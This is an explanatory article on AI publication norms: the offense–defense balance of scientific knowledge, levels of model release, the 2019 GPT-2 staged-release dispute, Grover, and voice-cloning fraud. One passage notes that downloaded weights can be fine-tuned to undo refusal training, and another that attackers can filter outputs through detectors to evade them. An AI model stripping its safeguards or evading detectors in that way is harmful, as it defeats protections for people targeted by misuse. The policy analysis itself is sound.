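# Publishing AI research and models: the offense–defense argument and structured access

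## How AI research is shared, and what the offense–defense balance means

Researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide how much of their work to share. They can describe a result in a paper, post the code that produced it, offer the finished system through a website, or let anyone download it. The same release can help both people who want to misuse the technology and people who want to prevent misuse. Since 2019, AI researchers have argued openly about which effect is larger. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe framed the question in terms borrowed from the study of war and tentatively concluded that publication is less likely to improve security in AI than in computer security. Shevlane later proposed structured access, which lets people use a model without receiving a copy of it.

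### What an AI publication contains

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, until the program turns its inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training. This saves a lot of money, because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises the research for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

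Besides the weights, a project can produce the idea behind it, a paper with detailed results, code, training data, and sometimes a finished tool that takes no expertise to use. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that these parts help different people. A new scientific insight is most useful to highly skilled groups that had almost reached it themselves. Code is more useful to less skilled people, since an expert can usually rebuild the program from the paper. Weights are most useful to people who could not afford the training, and there are more of these people when training takes more computing power.

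The choice of what to publish is partly a choice of whom to help. Suppose a new program imitates voices. A speech laboratory could work from the paper alone. A small software firm would want the code and probably the weights, while a fraudster with no technical training would need an app. Engineers at the bank the fraudster plans to telephone might use the weights to produce thousands of fake recordings and test a detector on them. Leaving out the code and tools may make less difference than it seems, because other people often write them once the paper is public.

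In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, sorts the parts of an AI system into three groups by purpose. The first gives access to the model itself, the second lets outsiders analyse its risks (documentation, test results, information about the training data), and the third lets them build a copy (training code, settings, a technical paper). The groups overlap because the original training data is needed to reproduce a model exactly and can also show outsiders what biases the model may have picked up. Developers have different reasons for withholding each kind of material, including privacy and consent for data, and competition or fear of misuse for training code.

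### From private models to open source

Developers can choose from several arrangements between keeping a model secret and releasing everything. The table follows the one in the 2026 report, which Bengio and colleagues adapted from a 2024 scheme by Rishi Bommasani. The example in the last row comes from Solaiman.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing: only the developer can use the model | Flamingo (Google) |
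| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular application, such as a chatbot | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests to the model from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model by further training | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it on any suitable computer | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download everything, within the limits of a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
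| Fully open | Download everything, and use, change and share it freely | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. When a company offers a model through an API, the customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the company runs the model on its own computers and sends back the answer, so the weights never leave the company. Because every request passes through its computers, the company can watch for risky behaviour, limit how many requests a customer makes, and close accounts.

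Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data, which changes its weights, to suit it to a task such as legal drafting or medical note-taking. A company can offer fine-tuning through an API by running the training on its own computers, with examples the customer supplies. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model without anyone's permission, and can use the same technique to undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

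Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them all that. Open-source software comes with a licence that leaves users largely free to change it and pass it on, and with the material they need to do so. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and with code for running them but none for training them. Bengio and colleagues therefore call such models *open-weight*, meaning only that anyone may download the weights.

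Solaiman had already placed releases on a six-level scale, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. The levels are fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. Most of them reappear in the 2026 table, which also splits API access by whether customers can fine-tune and the open end by licence. (BLOOM, a language model from a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, is fully open on Solaiman's scale but one row short of that in the 2026 table.) The newer table has no row for staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first and the strongest last. That seems right, since staging concerns timing and a developer can combine it with several of the other levels. For instance, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, ending by publishing the full weights.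 Stability AI planned to run its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Developers also choose whether to give access to everyone or only to selected people. Solaiman treats this as a separate decision, because a developer can restrict access to either a hosted model or a downloadable one. Restrictions work better on a hosted model, where the developer can withdraw access later. Researchers who have downloaded weights can give them to colleagues, and the developer may never find out.

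The largest step in the table is from API access to open weights, because nobody can reverse it. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies people have already made remain. Faults are also harder to fix, because the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, while the company behind a hosted model can correct a fault for all its users at once.

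### How a software flaw is reported and repaired

Computer security had an established routine for dangerous knowledge long before AI researchers needed one. The knowledge in question is a *vulnerability*, a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to read other people's files. The usual routine, often called coordinated or responsible disclosure, goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the company that makes the software.
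2. The company confirms the report and writes a *patch*, a change to the program that removes the flaw. This often takes a matter of weeks.
3. The company distributes the patch. Many programs on people's own computers update themselves over the internet, and on a website the repair takes effect immediately.
4. The researcher publishes the details.

Security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw, one AI researcher told Shevlane and Dafoe in an interview. Publishing still carries some risk then, since attackers can use the details against anyone who has not installed the patch. Security researchers accept the risk because publishing lets other programmers check their own software for the same mistake and lets users know that they need to update. They also accept it because a good patch removes the flaw completely, and because attackers may well have found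 the flaw anyway, as finding one usually takes much less effort than making a scientific discovery.

Shevlane and Dafoe name biosecurity, synthetic biology, cryptography and nuclear security as fields with dangerous knowledge that are more secretive than AI, though their researchers still argue about what to disclose. But AI researchers took much of their vocabulary from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and its critics also used arguments from computer security. Writers on AI stretched the word "patch" to cover changes in physical equipment or in people's habits, such as no longer trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. The main dispute in the Oxford paper is how far the comparison with computer security holds for such changes.

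### The offense–defense balance, from armies to knowledge

The other borrowed idea comes from international relations. Most later work builds on *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). It starts from the problem that the steps a state takes to make itself safer tend to make other states less safe. If one country enlarges its army purely for protection, its neighbours still face a larger army. The problem eases when defence has the advantage. For Jervis, offence has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. He divides this into two questions: how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar an opponent spends on attack, and whether striking first is an advantage.

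Most later authors kept the question about spending and dropped the one about striking first. They also extended the idea from the conquest of territory to other kinds of conflict, especially cyberattacks. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe accept this wider use but insist that a balance is always specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so there is no single balance for "technology" or "AI" as a whole.

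Their definition starts from a function that relates what each side invests to how well an attack goes. If the attacker invests $A$ and the defender invests $D$, the expected success of the attack is

$$E[S] = F(A, D).$$

To measure the balance, they fix a level of success $S^*$ and look for the smallest investment that would let the attacker expect it. The balance is the defender's investment divided by that amount:

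$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A, D) = S^*\}}.$$

The value is the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to succeed, so a larger value means an easier attack. If an attacker needs \$3 million to overcome a defence that cost \$1 million, the value is 1/3. An older definition, by Sean Lynn-Jones, would call this a balance of 3:1 and imply that \$6 million is just enough to overcome a \$2 million defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't assume that the ratio stays the same as spending grows. If the attacker needs only \$5 million against \$2 million, the value rises to 2/5 and the growth in spending has favoured offence. If the attacker needs \$10 million, the value falls to 1/5 and the growth has favoured defence.

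They argue that as both sides invest more, the same conflict can first favour the attacker and then the defender. A wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, but doubling the defender's budget pays for the other half and far more than doubles the wall's value. They cite the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border, and think it plausible that the German invasion of 1940 would have gone noticeably better for France had both countries spent twice as much. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, extra investment helps the attacker while spending is low, because there are still gaps to find, and helps the defender once spending is high enough to cover nearly all of them. They expect AI to act partly like extra investment, since it lets each side discover more flaws.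 The models are deliberately simple, though, and one would have to work out how much spending counts as high for each kind of attack.

A year later Shevlane and Dafoe applied the idea to an item of knowledge. They define the offense–defense balance of knowledge as the relative benefit that the knowledge brings to attackers and defenders in some existing situation. They credit their predecessors. In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire compared open-source software with military affairs. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and publicity prompts programmers to fix them, but an army that publishes the location of its land mines has little to learn from readers. In 2010 Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel asked whether a government should publish weaknesses in nuclear power stations. Their answer depended on how likely terrorists were to have the information already, and on how well the government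 could use openness to find and repair further weaknesses.

Defenders can have the advantage in a conflict while a particular piece of knowledge helps attackers more, or the reverse. For example, email filters might stop nearly all fraudulent messages, but a paper on how to evade them could still help fraudsters more than it helps the people who maintain the filters. Shevlane and Dafoe are concerned with the effect of the paper, whereas the 2026 safety report uses "offense–defense balance" in the older sense, for the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a field such as cybersecurity. Shevlane and Dafoe also list factors to weigh rather than giving a formula like the one from 2019. The result can change with the form of release, so publishing a paper might favour defenders even if publishing the same project's weights would not.

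### The authors and their institutions

When the paper appeared, Shevlane worked in Oxford's law faculty and Dafoe in its politics department. Both belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how companies and governments should handle the technology. According to GovAI's website, Dafoe founded the centre in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute, as the successor to two smaller groups at Yale and Oxford. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, had set up the institute in 2005 to study what its members called big-picture questions for human civilisation, including risks to humanity's survival.

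The centre left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. Dafoe had the chance of a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the university would not allow a dual appointment. Garfinkel, the co-author of the 2019 article, now leads the centre. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement attributes the closure to growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

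Dafoe and Shevlane both joined Google DeepMind after publishing the 2020 argument. The company has an obvious interest in the question, since Solaiman found in 2023 that Google and DeepMind accounted for more fully closed systems than any other developer. Dafoe still works there and sits on the centre's board, according to the Oxford Martin School's page *Allan Dafoe*. Shevlane wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on attempts to govern how AI researchers share their work, which is listed on GovAI's page *Toby Shevlane*. He has since left Google DeepMind to co-found Mantic, a London company that builds AI to forecast world events, as Tech.eu reported in *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025).

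## The case for open publication, as made in the GPT-2 dispute

The dispute that the Oxford paper examines began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and it can write by adding one predicted word after another. GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages and had 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights. Given an opening line, it could continue coherently for a page or more, though a good passage usually took a few tries. OpenAI published a technical paper, a smaller version of the model about 8% of the full size, and code for generating text with that version. It withheld the full model, the training code and the training data.

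In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abusive posts and spam. It called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some other groups could rebuild the model, but hoped few would at first, while researchers discussed what to do. A senior employee later told Shevlane, for his doctoral thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, that the choice was partly symbolic and that OpenAI wanted to start changing publication habits years before the change became very important.

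In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced the staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's first position. OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), presents staged release as the approach from February onwards. Between releases OpenAI watched for misuse, and it let four outside research groups study the versions it had not released. Meanwhile other people were building models of about the same size.

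| Date in 2019 | What outsiders could get | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Smallest GPT-2 | 124 million |
| May | Second GPT-2 | 355 million |
| Late May | Grover (University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI), full version only for researchers who asked | 1.5 billion |
| 20 August | Third GPT-2 | 774 million |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2 (two students at Brown University) | 1.5 billion |
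| September | CTRL (Salesforce); full Grover for everyone | 1.6 billion; 1.5 billion |
| 5 November | Full GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |

Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model comparable to the full GPT-2. The low end presumably reflects Grover, since its lead author, Rowan Zellers, vetted applicants largely by looking up their names on Google. OpenGPT-2 appeared two days after OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2. It scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests but better than the version OpenAI had just released. But several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 held back their larger models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA published the code for an even bigger one without the weights. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success,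 which seems fair.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, but it had mostly watched public forums and could easily have missed a government or a careful criminal group. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, hardly more than the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI described the release as the planned end of a test, but the senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the rival models had contributed to the decision. Solaiman and colleagues also conceded one of their critics' main points, that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could rebuild the model anyway.

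### Grover, a fake-news writer that detects fake news

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) made the most detailed case for openness and backed it with an experiment. The researchers built a model called Grover to write fake news, as a form of *threat modelling*, a computer security practice in which defenders work out in advance what an attacker would do. Grover had the same design as GPT-2 but was trained on news articles, and its user could specify the headline, outlet and date. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, paid raters rated its versions more trustworthy than the originals, by 2.42 to 2.19 on a three-point scale.

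The team then trained the generator to work as a detector, using 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, and tested it on 8,000 others. The largest version of Grover classified 92% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The team reports that the best other detectors reached 73%.

Zellers and colleagues think this works because of how the generator picks its words. If it chooses freely from the whole vocabulary, the text drifts away from normal English. So at each step it chooses only among the likeliest words, for example those that together account for 96% of the probability. People now and then use a word from outside that group. If a human writer stays inside it with probability $p$ at each word, the chance of staying inside for $n$ words is

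$$p^n,$$

which for $p = 0.96$ and $n = 100$ is under 2%. A long text without a single unlikely word is therefore suspicious. But to know which words were unlikely, a defender needs a model that assigns probabilities much as the generator does, and the obvious candidate is the generator itself.

They concluded that "if generators are kept private, then there will be little recourse against adversarial attacks." Another of their tests supports this. When the detector had seen only a few articles from the attacker's model, it did little better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to around 78%, so even a weaker public generator can give defenders useful training data.

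The detailed results are less encouraging than the 92%. Much of Grover's lead came from size, since the largest Grover had over four times as many parameters as any rival detector. Against the largest generator, a Grover of 355 million parameters scored 79.5%, and a GPT-2 of the same size scored 70%. Whenever the generator was larger than the Grover detecting it, accuracy fell to between 71% and 80%. This is a problem for the argument, because Zellers expected serious attackers to use larger models. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient, he put the cost of training the model at \$35,000 and noted that real adversaries have far more money.

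Even 92% accuracy is low for everyday use. In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector might need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts. Short texts may be harder still. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites research by Adelani and colleagues, who found that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately detect fake product reviews. The Grover experiment shows that having a generator helps a defender, at least with whole news articles. But the case for publishing depends on whether the generator helps defenders more than attackers, and the experiment doesn't measure how much it helps attackers.

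Another reason Zellers thought the risk was small was that Grover's articles still needed a lot of human direction to stay on message. Grover could also recognise GPT-2's articles with 96% accuracy. "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it", he told Shevlane. Still, he at first gave the full model only to researchers, in more than 30 teams, partly because some colleagues thought it was dangerous. He disliked having set the rules alone and suggested that a paper's reviewers might vote on whether to publish the model's weights.

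### Salesforce and the students at Brown

Richard Socher, the chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous. When his own team released the language model CTRL, he argued that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason to publish them. In a passage that Shevlane and Dafoe quote, he wrote that, as in information security, "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible" so that researchers can expose and guard against malicious uses. CTRL was easier to steer than GPT-2, as a user could ask for text in the style of a product review, a horror story or a forum for conspiracy theories.

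Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, added that science requires results others can reproduce, and that voluntary moratoriums by scientists had proved inadequate. They consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, before the release and attached a code of conduct, which they acknowledged had no legal force. Unlike the Grover team, they did not test a detector, so their claim to be helping defenders depends almost entirely on the comparison with computer security.

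In a companion paper, Socher and two colleagues argued against relying on the developer to control a language model, because so much happens after release. They estimated that training GPT-2 had cost \$250,000, while adapting BERT, a Google language model, to a new task cost about \$3. A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures, telling Shevlane that if a model is expensive to train and cheap to adapt, a developer who publishes the weights gives up the only chance to influence how people use it.

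Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the students behind OpenGPT-2, wanted to show that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because it was easy to rebuild. They argued that an attacker could rebuild it quietly and have the full model before defenders did. When they announced their model in *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, one reader objected that doing so required \$500,000, the value of the computing they had used. Gokaslan thought that figure was misleading. They had trained ten models and the first turned out best, so he believed a patient person could do it for under \$10,000.

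But Google had given the students free computing, as it had the Grover and CTRL teams. Shevlane suggests a commercial motive, since the projects advertised Google's chips. The students showed that capable programmers with a sponsor could rebuild GPT-2 within six months, which is little evidence that a fraudster with neither skills nor computers could do the same. The replication argument is much stronger for richer attackers. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, put the cost of replication at about \$100,000. He thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign power expanding its disinformation campaigns, and such a power could easily pay that much.

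### Public awareness and open research

Hugh Zhang of Stanford argued that publicity could be a defence against machine-written text. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), also in The Gradient, he distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Society has to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them protects nobody from fallout, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could fool people by having his enemies erased from photographs because few knew about such editing, whereas most people today have heard of Photoshop. Zhang expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way. He accepted a short delay for especially dangerous deceptive tools, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date.

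The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was more concerned about the effect on research. OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before the announcement, but independent researchers could not study the risks it warned of. The EFF feared that other companies would treat OpenAI's decision as permission to publish less, in a field where only a few organisations could afford the largest experiments. It asked OpenAI to give at least academics full access.

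Events partly supported the EFF's argument. The University of Washington researchers had asked for access to GPT-2 and found the offer too restricted for their work, so they built Grover. The students at Brown had also originally wanted to study GPT-2. In both cases, restricting researchers' access to the model helped bring about the public copies that the restrictions were meant to delay.

Howard also thought that people could counter machine-made disinformation only with the same tools, and that this defence needed many people. He argued that large groups of volunteers had repeatedly built impressive things, such as Wikipedia. But he also saw value in a warning period, and compared an unannounced release to a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a software flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should publish.

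### What the arguments took from computer security

Most of these critics agreed that attackers would get such a model anyway, that studying an attack helps people build the defence, and that secrecy fails. Shevlane and Dafoe trace all three claims to the older debate about software flaws, in which "security through obscurity" is a dismissive name for protecting a system by hiding how it works. Gokaslan, for instance, objected that OpenAI's delay of several months was longer than the month or so that is common for software flaws.

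Peter Swire's contrast between open-source software and minefields suggests that these claims hold when a secret is hard to keep and outsiders can help with the repair. GPT-2 resembled software in that others soon reproduced it and outside researchers had something to contribute. Repair is the doubtful condition, because a programmer who learns of a flaw can remove it, while a researcher who studies GPT-2 gets at best a detector that websites must then adopt and that a larger model may evade. Shevlane and Dafoe start from this difference in their reply to advocates of openness.

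The EFF had already used this difference against OpenAI, pointing out that fake news had no software maker to notify and no date by which the danger would be over. That is a good objection to the term "responsible disclosure", but it also weakens Socher's argument, because publishing the model can't prompt a patch that nobody can issue.

Zhang's argument from public awareness doesn't depend on the comparison with software, because the repair he has in mind is making readers more aware. The appeals to reproducible science and to fair access don't depend on it either.

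### The defence of OpenAI's choice

The Gradient also published a reply to Zhang by Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student. In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), he worried less about fake articles than about *astroturfing*, or faking grassroots support for a cause. Investigators had spotted a flood of fake comments to the US communications regulator because they were nearly identical. GPT-2 could make each one different, and a model's lapses in logic are harder to notice in short comments. The poor results on fake reviews suggest that short comments are harder for detectors than the case Zellers tested.

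Zelikman doubted that awareness would help as much as it had with Photoshop. People can learn to distrust photographs because they mostly use them to back up what somebody has said or written. If they have to distrust writing too, websites could verify everyone's identity, or people could listen only to those they already trust, but both remedies are unpleasant. He conceded that a copy of GPT-2 would probably be online within a few months, and that the companies and governments with the most to gain could build their own. He still thought the delay worthwhile because it gave lawmakers some time and researchers some practice on a case where mistakes would do little harm.

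The argument about practice changed at least one person's mind. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody talked him out of it. (His version later proved much weaker than the original.) OpenAI's head of policy explained the risks of disinformation to him, but he still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that AI researchers needed to get used to caution before they built something worse. Leahy agreed at once and kept the model to himself. He told Shevlane that the existing norm was to "publish everything or we will make fun of you". The researcher's argument would hold even if GPT-2 were easy to replicate and withholding it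 prevented no misuse, provided that the habit of caution lasted.

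## The Oxford argument that AI findings are harder to defend against than software flaws

Shevlane and Dafoe presented their paper at a conference in New York in February 2020, three months after OpenAI released the full GPT-2. They objected that people arguing about GPT-2 had taken conclusions from computer security without checking whether the conditions behind them also hold in AI. So they listed the conditions that determine whether publishing research does more to promote deliberate misuse or to prevent it, and considered how each applies to AI. They didn't judge whether OpenAI had been right to delay the release.

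### What attackers and defenders gain from a publication

Publishing makes little difference if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call *counterfactual possession*. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from one another, so withholding research achieves less if one capable group is likely to find the same thing and share it. They might also read it in somebody else's paper, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that possibility when deciding whether to publish. Excluding it is probably the most disputable part of their scheme.

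The attacker must also have the *capacity to absorb and apply* the research. Many criminals don't read scientific papers or wouldn't understand them. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useful only to someone with money, equipment and further expertise. Research meant for defence can also help attackers, because a description of a detector can show them how to get past it.

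The same two conditions apply to defenders. A bank gains little from reading about the attack if it could have worked it out anyway, or if nobody there can follow the paper. A publication can help defenders by giving them an idea for a defence or by alerting them to a danger. Alerts help most where weaknesses are numerous and hidden, as in software. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, defenders probably know about it already.

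For defenders there are three further conditions:

- **People working on solutions.** The publication has to prompt more individuals or organisations to look for a defence.
- **Availability of a solution.** A good defence has to be possible. This depends on whether the weakness lies deep in the system or near its surface, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether detection is enough to stop or deter it. Some attacks overwhelm any defence.
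- **Cost of spreading it.** The owner of a website can change its code for every visitor at once. Other repairs require millions of people to act, and people install software updates far more readily than they change their locks or their habits.

The defender's benefit therefore depends on more conditions than the attacker's. An attacker gains from a publication if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. For the publication to protect anyone, somebody must also look for a solution, find one and get people to adopt it, and a failure at any of these steps removes most of the benefit. The amount of harm at stake doesn't change which side gains more, but misjudging which side gains more does more damage when the stakes are higher. Publishing a flaw in Facebook has larger consequences, good or bad, than publishing one in a small website.

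### The Goldilocks zone

Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose that publishing a method raises a novice's chance of being able to use it from 0% to 5%, a competent programmer's from 10% to 80%, and a leading laboratory's from 90% to 95%. Publication helps the programmer far more than the laboratory, although the laboratory would be the most dangerous of the three if it turned to crime.

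The width of the zone depends on how hard the knowledge is to discover and to apply. In what they call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so even very capable groups benefit from reading about it and the zone has no upper end. The opposite extreme is the "script kiddie" case, named after a dismissive term for people who run attack programs that others wrote. The knowledge takes almost no skill to apply, so the zone extends down to beginners.

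The parts of an AI publication therefore help different people. A strong new idea extends the publication's usefulness to more skilled people, code to less skilled people, and weights to people who could run the model but not pay to train it.

AI researchers often publish all of these together, and Shevlane explains why in his thesis. Most scientists describe things they find in nature, whereas AI researchers build the thing they study. The best description of a trained model is the model itself, so a researcher who shares it to let colleagues check the results also gives everybody else a working machine. Shevlane writes that AI systems have a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people at first treat them as scientific objects rather than hazardous machines.

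Publishing can also give defenders an ability they lacked. It could therefore improve security if most of the people who newly gain the ability want to protect others and can do something useful with it.

### Software flaws, viruses, master keys and uranium

Nearly every condition favors disclosing software flaws. For example, attackers are likely to find them anyway, and patches are easy to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe then look at fields where problems are much harder to fix.

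Some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Research on how to manufacture such a virus therefore does little to help defenders. The case for publishing it would be stronger if scientists could develop a treatment reasonably quickly.

The example of locks is closer to computer security, and it involved a computer security researcher, Matt Blaze. Hotels, offices and apartment buildings often have a master key that opens every door. In 2003 Blaze published a way to derive the master key from a single ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. But master keys are useful, and replacing them means changing the locks by hand in every building. Airports and oil facilities have a similar difficulty with drones, because a drone can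 approach from many directions and strike at many points, so guards can't simply block its path.

They ask whether anyone should have published the engineering of uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan could each have used it to threaten the other's cities, but neither could have used it for protection, with small exceptions such as knowing how large the explosion is and that fallout is dangerous. In a footnote, they also mention deterrence, since a country with its own bomb can retaliate. This complication deserves more than a footnote, because it means knowledge can sometimes protect people without any repair. It probably matters less for most AI misuse, where the victim of an anonymous fraudster has nobody to retaliate against.

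They think these differences help explain why some fields are more secretive than others. The Manhattan Project scientists who built the first atomic bombs shared less than influenza researchers and locksmiths, who often share less than people who find software flaws. Each field also talks about disclosure in ways that assume an answer about whether to disclose. Telling users about a danger so that they can "make decisions for themselves" sounds empowering when they can install an update, but much less so when they can do nothing about it.

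The comparison shows that the benefits of publishing vary a lot between fields. Shevlane and Dafoe picked the examples for their differences from software, so the comparison can't show where AI falls in that range. They need claims about AI itself to establish that.

### Three claims about AI

Shevlane and Dafoe's main claim is that AI misuse tends to exploit social arrangements, which are harder to repair than code. AI automates things that normally take human intelligence, so it can stand in for a person wherever people deal with one another, such as on the telephone, on social media, in online banking or at a poker table. The "vulnerability" may then be an ordinary and useful part of social life. They argue that digital systems are generally the easiest to change on a large scale, and that physical and social systems are often much harder to change.

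They give the same answer to people who wanted to deal with text generators by warning the public. Constantly doubting what one reads is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information as well. They accept that some technical, institutional or behavioural remedy will exist in many cases. They claim only that the weaknesses will, on average, be harder to patch than software flaws.

A second claim is that attackers can use detectors, such as the one built from Grover, to discard every output that the detector catches and send only the rest. The Grover team found that articles filtered in this way were harder to detect, unless the detector first trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. This weakens the argument for publishing a generator to help people build detectors, because the detectors would work only while their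 builders kept them private. Even an accurate detector may be too expensive or intrusive for anybody to use.

Their last claim is that publishing an insight may help defenders less than attackers, because defenders are more likely to have found it anyway. The claim concerns all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. A government running a disinformation campaign might employ researchers who can do the work themselves, but most wrongdoers have less talent and computing power. Many people could rebuild a model from a paper without being able to come up with the idea in it. The defenders, meanwhile, may be large technology companies such as Facebook, which employed many AI researchers and planned to spend more than \$3.7 billion on safety and security in 2019. A company like that is among the most likely to find the insight on its own.

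This last claim has a weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe consider the whole range of attackers but mostly the richest defenders. They do say that the defenders vary from case to case, and on a platform such as Facebook the platform's own staff probably matter most. But universities, small banks and local newspapers also defend people, and publication could help them a lot because they can't hire a research department. The University of Washington team that built Grover was a defender of this kind, and it had to build its own model because OpenAI's offer of access was too restricted. If small defenders do much of the useful work in some area, the claim supports publishing there.

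### A chief executive's cloned voice

In 2019, criminals used AI-generated speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. In a similar fraud, scammers who cloned an executive's voice stole \$35 million from a Japanese firm, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Shevlane and Dafoe use the 2019 case to show the difficulty of repair and detection, but all of their conditions can be applied to it. Suppose a university laboratory has built a program that copies any voice from a short recording and must decide what to publish.

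Counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would obtain the program even if it were not published, depends on the attacker. An intelligence service could probably build the program itself, but an ordinary fraud gang could not, though it might buy one from another gang.

*Capacity to apply, attackers.* Few fraudsters could do anything with the paper, but nearly all could use a finished app. They could manage the other steps themselves, which are finding a recording of the executive and the name of an employee who can make payments. The recording may be easy to find if the executive gives interviews.

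*Counterfactual possession by defenders.* Without publication, a telephone company or a large bank could still hire speech researchers, but a firm of thirty people could not. The laboratory could also warn the public without publishing the program. Anyone who hears a good imitation can see how it could be misused, and playing one on the evening news would reach millions of people.

Defenders differ in what published material they can apply. The small firm has no use for code or weights, but its accountant can act on a clear warning. People who build detectors would want the model itself so they could use it to produce training examples.

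*People working on solutions.* Releasing the model would probably attract more academics to the problem of detecting fake speech.

*Availability of a solution.* People treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, and few would want to give up such a useful habit. Software that screened calls for artificial speech might involve surveillance of private conversations and a lot of computation, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe don't discuss a simpler remedy that lets people keep trusting familiar voices in everyday life. A company can change its payment procedure to forbid staff to send money on the strength of a call and require them to ring back on a number they already have.

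A manager can impose the rule on a whole company in an afternoon, but each company has to do this separately because no automatic update can spread it. Families are in a worse position, since a grandparent who hears what sounds like a grandchild in trouble has no payment procedure to follow.

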